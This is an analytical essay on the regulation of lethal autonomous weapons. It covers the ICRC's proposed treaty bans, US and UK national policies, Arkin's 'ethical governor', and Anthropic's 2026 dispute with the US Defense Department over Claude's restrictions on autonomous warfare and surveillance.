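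Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines could follow the law better than people do. The ICRC replies that people launch both kinds of weapon, so the comparison should be between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not specifically chosen. That correction is fair, but it doesn't settle which method harms fewer civilians. The ICRC says autonomy makes the existing difficulties worse, yet a munition that homes in only on radar signals might well kill fewer bystanders than a barrage of unguided rockets fired at the same radar.

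### Killing by target profile

The second argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, the UN expert who called for a halt in 2013, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives overall. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. The ICRC makes a similar case about human agency and dignity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

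1. Respecting the dignity of the people one kills in war requires, at a minimum, that someone deliberate about whether to kill them.
2. Only a moral agent can deliberate in this sense, and a machine is not one.
3. When a weapon kills a person because sensor readings match a target profile, no moral agent has deliberated about killing that person.
4. Such a killing therefore violates the person's dignity, even if the person was a lawful target.

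An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) says these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ICRC adds that a soldier may hold fire out of mercy even when the law permits a shot, and that this possibility is lost without the soldier. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit, takes an absolute position in *The machines must not choose who dies*, a personal essay on the ICRC's blog, arguing that talk of "acceptable risk" obscures the fact that nobody has the death on their conscience at the moment it happens.

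Critics answer that killing people with shells or mines respects their dignity no more than killing them with autonomous weapons does. An artillery crew that fires on a trench does not know who is in it, and a soldier who lays a mine may be dead by the time someone steps on it. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons go against human dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

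Advocates can fairly reply that most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC regards a mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon and the 1997 ban as a precedent. However, the precedent supports the rule better than it supports the dignity argument, since states banned these mines largely because they killed civilians indiscriminately.

Someone decided to fire the shell at that trench at that moment, believing that enemy soldiers were in it, and could have decided not to. If a commander sends a munition to search a district for anyone who matches a profile, nobody considers the particular people it finds. This difference is real but one of degree, because a commander who activates a munition for five minutes over an enemy trench may know as much about the people below as the artillery crew does. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search widely and for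 a long time, and does not show that every anti-personnel autonomous weapon is worse than artillery.

The dignity argument also fits awkwardly with treating human targets differently from objects. Tanks and warships have crews, and a munition that selects a tank by its shape kills the people inside just as mechanically. The ICRC says its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people but are most acute when people are the target. A 2020 report it published with SIPRI acknowledged that similar concerns could arise with inhabited vehicles and buildings. If dignity were the only reason for the treaty, it would be hard to explain why a machine may select a crewed tank but not a rifleman.

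### The ban on weapons that target people

The law of war provides a better explanation. A tank will almost certainly still be a military objective when the munition reaches it, but a person can gain or lose legal protection within seconds. Attackers must spare soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless, as well as civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting.

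The ICRC gives examples of how hard these judgements are. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is still protected if the aim is to sell them, but can be a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. States also interpret a white flag differently. Belgium and France are among those that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States are among those that treat it as a request to talk.

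No target profile could list every sign that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, so the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. Using a large swarm could also violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, if the swarm kept striking soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering.

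People misjudge surrender too, sometimes because they are afraid, and an artillery crew miles away cannot see a white flag. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it could wait longer before firing. Better software might also recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened conscript does. The ICRC doubts this because the meaning of a gesture depends on its context, but that is a judgement about technology and could be wrong. If the ICRC is wrong, the legal case for the ban would weaken and advocates would have to rely more on the argument from dignity.

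Advocates think the ban is essential for other reasons too. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC warned that security forces might use these weapons outside war. A munition that attacks anyone carrying a rifle could never meet the last-resort standard of human rights law. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), which argued for such a ban two years before the ICRC did, noted growing concern about algorithmic bias, where software makes more errors about some groups of people than others. Advocates also expect the weapons to spread. According to Owuamanam, fewer than ten countries had armed drones in 2010 and more than forty do now, while over 65 armed groups have some kind of drone. Owuamanam fears that the people least able to build or resist autonomous weapons will be the most likely targets.

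The ICRC wants the ban in place before armies adopt such weapons. States did this with blinding lasers, which they prohibited in 1995 before anyone had fielded them. Apart from landmines, the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use in 2021. But Owuamanam cites reports that a loitering munition attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a person authorising the specific strike. If those reports are correct, such weapons were first used before the ICRC proposed the ban. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, were warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

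Despite this pressure, the July 2026 draft of the UN text contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC proposed adding paragraph 35 bis, which would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The paragraph would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way, such as a drone that searches camera images for human shapes.

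The ICRC supported the draft without making this paragraph a condition. It called the text a strong enough basis for negotiations and said the missing rules would have to go into the eventual treaty. That helped protect what states had already agreed, but it also let the talks move to drafting in 2027 without an agreed ban on targeting people, the rule that many advocates care about most. On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Review Conference, the ICRC Humanitarian Law and Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit the question of a ban.

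### What "military by nature" would cover

The ICRC's other addition, paragraph 36(b) bis, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Commanders can attack any such object, subject to the other rules of war, but the ICRC's restriction would let autonomous weapons attack only those that qualify by their nature.

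| Object | What makes it a lawful target | Could an autonomous weapon attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, warship, fighter jet or military radar | Nature | Yes, within the other limits |
| Hill that controls a road | Location | No |
| Bridge that enemy troops are about to cross | Purpose | No |
| Hotel housing soldiers | Use | No |
| Civilian truck carrying soldiers | Use | No |

Military objects are also easier for sensors to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that detects a particular type of submarine by its sound. But a weapon that targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The rule would not protect people living next to a tank, so the ICRC also wants to keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present.

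The restriction would have military disadvantages. An army whose enemies travel in pickup trucks could hardly use autonomous weapons against them, while those enemies could use such weapons against its tanks. The army could still attack the trucks with remotely piloted drones, but these need a radio link that the enemy may jam. The ICRC itself lists the ability to keep attacking without communications among the military benefits that supporters claim for autonomy. The rule would therefore sometimes forbid autonomous attacks when commanders most want them. Advocates accept this disadvantage because an operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot call off its attack on a truck that now carries refugees.

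### Why advocates think general law is not enough

The ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from existing law, which raises the question of why a treaty is needed.

Advocates answer that the existing rules are too general to restrain a state that wants more freedom. An attacker must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and governments can reasonably disagree about what these words require. Each government reviews its own weapons using its own interpretation. In a hard war, it can choose the most permissive interpretation without admitting that it has broken any rule. The ICRC fears that if enough governments do so, their practice will erode the protection the law now gives.

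Governments already disagree on points that matter for autonomous weapons. Ten countries, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that commanders should weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", and the United States takes a similar view. If a swarm strikes forty radars and one of them is beside a clinic, then on a broad reading, the value of disabling the whole air-defence network could help justify the strike near the clinic. The ICRC would allow this reasoning only if the strikes formed part of one limited, coordinated attack. Otherwise, the commander would have to justify each strike separately.

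The history of landmines supports the advocates of such a treaty. States adopted general restrictions on mines in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, including fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could remain active. Most states then decided that even these were insufficient and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows how precise a treaty can be. To escape its ban, a weapon that releases explosive submunitions must contain fewer than ten of them. Each must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. A numerical limit on submunitions leaves far less room for legal dispute than a rule against excessive harm.

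However, the proposed treaty would also have vague terms. Its ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how much understanding counts as "sufficient", and a government could interpret that word as loosely as it now interprets "feasible". The other proposals are clearer, because it is usually easier to establish whether a target profile represents people, or whether a weapon attacks tanks or hotels, than whether a commander took every feasible precaution. The ICRC (2026) adds that clear rules would help manufacturers avoid costly redesigns.

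A harder problem is that the governments with the most permissive interpretations may refuse to join. After the Review Conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. Supporters could then write a strong treaty without American or Russian consent, as other states did with landmines, but it would not bind either country. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers' reluctance to give up mines has hampered efforts to eliminate them, but it also points to a vast fall in mine victims since the 1997 treaty. That suggests a ban can do a great deal of good without every major power, although the fall alone does not show how much the treaty contributed.

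Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said in 2021 that new rules should clarify existing law and also add to it. A government that agrees with the ICRC's reading of the law could put the resulting limits in its own military manual without waiting for a treaty. But the proposed ban on targeting people rests partly on ethics. A government that believes its anti-personnel weapons can comply with existing law is unlikely to follow that ban unless it agrees to a new obligation.

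## The case for existing law and national rules

The governments that oppose a treaty accept that autonomous weapons need legal limits. The United States, Russia, India and Israel argue that the law of war already sets those limits, and that each state should apply them through its own rules for designing, testing and approving weapons.

The United States has made this case at the greatest length, in working papers for the GGE and in a 16-page reply to the UN Secretary-General's request for states' views. Israel's reply was two pages long. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) counted 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states and international organisations.

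### Why the type of machine makes no legal difference

The law of war can cover a weapon without naming it. The United States' working paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls that law a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In its 2024 reply, the United States compares software to rocket fuel. The law is concerned with how people use a rocket, not whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. On this view, the kind of algorithm that picks out a target is equally irrelevant, and the law should focus on how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do.

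A commander who sends a munition to destroy radars therefore needs good reason to expect it to hit military radars and spare civilians. The munition only has to establish facts, such as whether a signal comes from a known type of military radar, and does not have to interpret the law.

The United States proposed a test for such cases in 2023, in a set of Draft Articles written with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Under this test, people may rely on a machine to select targets only if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Due diligence can depend on how well they expect the machine to perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile could justify automatic fire much more easily than a commander with an hour to spare and a drone overhead that could check the target.

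The United States also says that its decades-long use of the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and the Phalanx gun has raised no legal controversy. That is good evidence that the law does not forbid machines to select targets. But these systems mainly shoot at incoming missiles, and few civilian objects have a similar speed and course. Their use is therefore weak evidence of how the law applies to a munition that searches roads for trucks.

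The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" in its policy because it distinguishes control over a weapon from judgement about the use of force. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever software recommends a strike has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Giving up control can also serve a person's intentions, as when a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, then returns control to the pilot. According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the key issue is whether machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend.

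The button example shows a weakness in any rule that only requires a person to approve each shot. The aircraft example is less helpful because pilots almost always want to avoid the ground, so engineers can build that intention into the system. But a commander may have no settled intention about a vehicle that nobody has seen yet.

### Where the four governments differ

Israel takes a stricter view than the United States of what counts as law. It told the Secretary-General that international law does not require "human control" and that predictability and reliability are not rules of IHL. These ideas may help people apply the rules, but Israel objects to prohibitions that use them. It would therefore have to reject the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, however it is worded.

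The United States has been more willing to put rules in writing. It wants states to explain how each existing rule applies to autonomous weapons, and the Draft Articles even follow the two-tier structure that treaty advocates favour. The first tier bans weapons designed to target civilians, to spread terror among them, or to carry out attacks that would always cause excessive civilian harm. It also bans weapons designed for attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Nearly all of this is already unlawful, so a state could accept the first tier without giving up any weapon it can lawfully use now.

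Russia has told the GGE that people should keep control over these weapons but each state should choose the form of control. It also stresses defence interests more openly than the others. Le Poidevin reported during the September 2026 talks that India also thinks existing law is enough. India voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution but not against the 2024 one.

### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

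The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) argues that states should encourage autonomous technology because it can reduce civilian deaths. It describes five ways this could happen. The last column of the table compares them with the limits the ICRC has proposed.

| Benefit | American example | Would the ICRC's rules restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that disarm themselves | Anti-aircraft rounds that self-destruct before they fall to the ground | No; the ICRC wants such mechanisms in some autonomous weapons |
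| Better knowledge of where civilians are | Software that searches hours of surveillance video | No, because people still choose the targets |
| Better forecasts of damage | Planning software that estimates civilian harm in minutes | No |
| Automated selection and engagement | Submunitions that use sensors to find and hit individual tanks | Yes, near civilians |
| Less need to return fire immediately | Guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells | Possibly, at a base in a populated area |

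Most of these benefits would survive a treaty, including the one in the paper's best-known example. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years, in hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater accuracy reduced the number of bombs needed, but people had chosen the target, so the example is evidence for precise guidance, not for or against letting machines choose targets.

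The submunitions are a better example, because each one finds its own tank instead of exploding somewhere in a wide area. The paper also describes a bomb of about 200 pounds, then under development, that could search for and classify targets. Its accuracy would allow it to use a small warhead. If a treaty kept such weapons out of places where civilians live, some armies might use larger and cruder ones there. The United States warns that a ban could have this effect, favouring "dumb" weapons over "smart" ones.

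That is a serious risk, but the paper does not compare civilian deaths from weapons that choose their own targets with deaths from equally accurate weapons that people aim. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the benefit comes from autonomy and how much from better sensors and guidance, which a treaty would not restrict.

### Whether it is too early for a ban

The United States warns against "hasty judgments" about technology that is still developing and says that technical criteria in a definition may soon become obsolete. Israel likewise expects people's understanding of these weapons to change.

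The American definition avoids much of this problem. It covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. The United States chose this approach so that advances in the field would not make the definition outdated. The GGE's definition of September 2026 also describes what a weapon does, and the United States joined the consensus on it.

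The argument about timing is much stronger against the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people than against its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, unless one accepts the argument from dignity. If machines one day recognised surrender better than soldiers do, the ban on targeting people would still forbid their use, and changing it would require new negotiations. The ban on unpredictable weapons would not need changing, since it would no longer cover a weapon once engineers had learned to predict its effects.

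### The problem of proportionality

Critics of relying on existing law often cite proportionality. The law sets no number of civilian deaths that a given target can justify, so someone has to judge each case, and no general rule guarantees that anyone will do so when a machine selects the target and the time of attack. Both the expected civilian harm and the military gain can change after launch. If the target is a radar, for example, a bus may stop beside it. The radar may also lose most of its military value if the rest of the enemy's air defences collapse, a change the munition's sensors cannot detect.

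The American position suggests that the duty falls on the people who decide to attack, and depends on the information available to them at the time. Artillery crews also act on information that may be out of date when the shell lands. A commander can compare the worst harm a munition might plausibly do within its limits of area and time with the least valuable target it might find. If the harm would not be excessive even then, the commander can launch it. If the commander has no reasonable basis for a comparison, existing law already forbids the attack. Israel adds that applying a context-dependent rule like this one is separate from deciding whether a type of weapon is unlawful in itself.

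This is a good answer for a munition that flies for five minutes over a well-observed area. If the munition searches for six hours, the worst case may be so bad that the commander could almost never launch it near civilians. A less careful commander might guess, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. The ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians would avoid most of these judgements, but it would forbid some attacks that a careful commander could lawfully make.

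If general law leaves so much to commanders, the national rules that prepare them and their weapons matter a great deal. The United States has published the most detailed rules.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

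Its central rule requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how a weapon uses force. The United States explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon, and sometimes less human involvement is better, as when a gun has to stop a missile.

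Even the Pentagon has described this rule inaccurately. In June 2026 a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without further human intervention, then explains how to get one approved.

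Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that hunts for rocket launchers. Officials first have to decide whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The GGE's chair made almost the same distinction in September 2026. No operator has selected the launchers this munition will find, so it is autonomous.

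Officials then check whether it is exempt from review by senior leaders. The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations;
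- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the weapon selects objects as targets. A supervised gun that protected a base by selecting approaching people as targets would therefore need senior review. This is the closest the directive comes to the ICRC's distinction between people and objects, but reviewers can still approve the gun.

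The loitering munition fits none of the exemptions, so senior officials must approve it twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | Main points they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within intended limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
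| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly; training is adequate; monitoring is in place; lawyers have completed their review |

If the munition cannot finish an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator. If the Army later wants to use it against trucks as well as launchers, or to change its algorithms substantially, the munition may need both approvals again.

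Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, must be tested. Testers have to use realistic conditions and assume an enemy that adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. When engineers change the software after the weapon enters service, they have to test it again to check that its safety features still work.

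Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself does not state an acceptable error rate. It calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a senior reviewer could accept a higher risk of error for a weapon that the military badly needs.

### Waivers, secrecy and what the directive leaves out

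In cases of "urgent military need", any official who takes part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality, but it could enter service without the senior approvals, the only procedure in which leaders responsible for policy, technology and military operations must all agree. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which the U.S. Congress passed as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defence secretary to give notice of such waivers.

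Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive may have stopped or improved dangerous weapons, but the public record does not show whether it has. This weakens the argument that national rules make a treaty unnecessary, since other governments would have to take those rules on trust.

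The directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and any system that is not itself a weapon, so software that ranks targets for an officer can escape its requirements. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, Just Security, 2026) favours a more modest update of the existing definitions.

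### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the new version every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI through "undue bureaucracy". It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could put pressure on the directive's two rounds of senior approval.

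The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop those approvals, however, and other passages could support strict rules. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each word. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers did not intend. Three months later, American diplomats helped remove the word "reliable" from the UN text, although their president had signed a usable definition of it.

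The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it never mentions "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's central phrase. A weapon can meet the first standard without meeting the second. If a munition follows its orders exactly, it respects the chain of command, even if the officer who launched it had no idea what it would find.

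The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, the day before the GGE adopted its report. Tan reported for Xinhua that the government had still not published a new directive in late September, and none appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the senior reviews, the exemptions or the rule on human judgement will change. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which its planners want ready for initial operations by October 2027.

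Congress may settle some of these questions itself. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more concrete. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses.

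The bill accepts autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Liang links senators' interest to unease about the administration's AI policies, including its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate rules' chances of becoming law uncertain. Passing them would answer the common criticism that a ministry can rewrite its own national policy whenever it likes. One practical weakness of the Senate's plan is that it relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

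### Britain's looser policy

Britain takes a similar position, though its public policy is less detailed. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement of June 2022, its Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore use the loitering munition that hunts rocket launchers, provided people had set suitable limits on where, when and what it could attack.

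The British wording is slightly stricter in one respect, because it requires people to be involved, whereas the American directive requires a design that allows them to exercise judgement. Britain also has a firmer legal duty to check new weapons, because it is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews, and the United States is not. But neither "appropriate" nor "context-appropriate" specifies how long a weapon may search or how much an officer must know about the area, so two allies could apply these words to the same weapon and reach different answers.

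### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States has tried to spread its approach through voluntary commitments. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a list of ten measures that apply to all military uses of AI. Several resemble requirements in the directive, such as testing systems for clearly defined uses and being able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

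Unlike the GGE's work, the declaration covers decision-support software. But it is not legally binding, and each endorsing state decides for itself whether it has done enough testing or training.

Its present standing is unclear. Trump's 2026 memorandum does not mention it, and the United States refused that February to sign the A Coruña summit's declaration. However, JURIST reported that American diplomats at the Review Conference in November still preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. A government can stop following a voluntary declaration without formally withdrawing, so American support could lapse without any public announcement.

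## The case for waiting until the technology is proven reliable

Some people do not object in principle to a machine choosing whom to kill, but they think today's machines are not good enough at it. They would let armed forces use an autonomous weapon once tests showed that its attacks complied with the law of war well enough. Until then, they want people to keep choosing the targets.

### Arkin's argument that robots could outperform soldiers

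Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). His argument starts from how people behave in war. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted needlessly hitting civilians or damaging their property.

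Arkin argued that a robot would have advantages over these soldiers because it has no need to protect itself, feels no fear or anger, and can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes believed an Iranian airliner was a fighter descending to attack, even though the ship's computer showed that it was climbing, and they shot it down, killing 290 people.

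These advantages would be of little use if the robot could not apply the law. Arkin therefore designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against constraints taken from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The governor blocks lethal force unless the robot's orders call for it and no constraint forbids it. It also weighs the expected harm to civilians. In one simulation, it blocked an attack on fighters gathered in a cemetery because the rules protected cemeteries.

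Arkin's standard is that robots should follow the law better than human soldiers do, even if they still make mistakes. If robots met this standard, using them would reduce civilian deaths, and a permanent ban would prevent that. Arkin did not think existing robots met the standard, and he later supported a moratorium until they did.

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, replied that robots could not recognise whom the law protects. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little help in identifying one. The cemetery simulation avoided this problem by using a map, which can show where a cemetery is but not which people in it are mourners. If a camera's software mistakes a shepherd's stick for a rifle, the governor will apply the rules for attacking riflemen and may approve the shot. Sharkey's objection was very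 strong in 2010. Better image recognition has weakened it since, but it still means testers would have to assess the whole weapon and not just its legal rules.

Arkin's comparison is also questionable because much of the benefit would remain if software advised soldiers and they made the decision. For example, software could have warned the Vincennes crew that the airliner was climbing. Arkin also suggested that robots could watch nearby soldiers and report abuses, which does not require arming the robots. An autonomous weapon should therefore have to outperform soldiers who have good software, which is harder than outperforming soldiers without it. Arkin's comparison works best where jamming prevents people and machines from working together.

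The governor also enforces only the constraints its owners give it. A soldier may refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but a government that wanted to shoot them could leave out the constraint against doing so. Arkin's argument therefore applies only to armed forces that are already trying to obey the law.

### What Anthropic refused

In 2026 a similar argument led to a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the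 company to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic was refusing only some military work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), dated 26 February, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he thought current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

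Language models such as Claude learn patterns from huge amounts of data, and they can reproduce mistakes in it or act in ways their developers did not intend. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that these risks grow when a model acts with little supervision. In January Amodei had told the department that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Edge cases, which are unusual situations in which a system may fail, are common on battlefields.

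Amodei's second reason was that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. Greater accuracy alone would therefore not have met his objection. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

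The company objected to surveillance for a different reason. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, Amodei said that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Making the model more reliable would not resolve that objection, and might make the surveillance more intrusive.

### The department's case for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. In remarks quoted by Tech Policy Press, he said the department would judge models on whether they were accurate, relevant to its missions and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

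The department's main argument was that the elected president and Congress should decide how the country fights, rather than an unelected software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, an article for the America First Policy Institute, likewise argued that the federal government, including Congress, should set the terms of war.

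Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A crew defending a base against missiles could not wait for a supplier to answer the phone. That is a good reason not to depend on last-minute exceptions, but it is a weak argument against a restriction that commanders know about in advance and can plan around. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

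Amodei had accepted that the department makes military decisions and had offered to help it move to another supplier, so the dispute was mainly about whether a company may refuse to sell its product for a lawful use. The think tank AEI thought it reasonable for the state to decide which military uses are lawful, but objected to retaliation against a company that refuses the state's terms. This distinction is sound, because the government's authority over war does not entitle it to any particular company's product.

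According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the department also argued that military policy and legislation already covered the uses Anthropic wanted to restrict. For weapons this was only partly true, since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after senior review. A weapon could pass that review even if the company that built its AI model expected the model to fail.

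Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) agreed that companies should not set these limits. But it argued that people who want limits on military AI should work to repair democratic institutions rather than rely on companies, whose resistance rarely lasts.

### The designation and the court rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei rejected the demand on the 26th and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the department was calling the company a danger while treating Claude as essential.

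On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on the 4th. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

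The department had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
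| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on almost all claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
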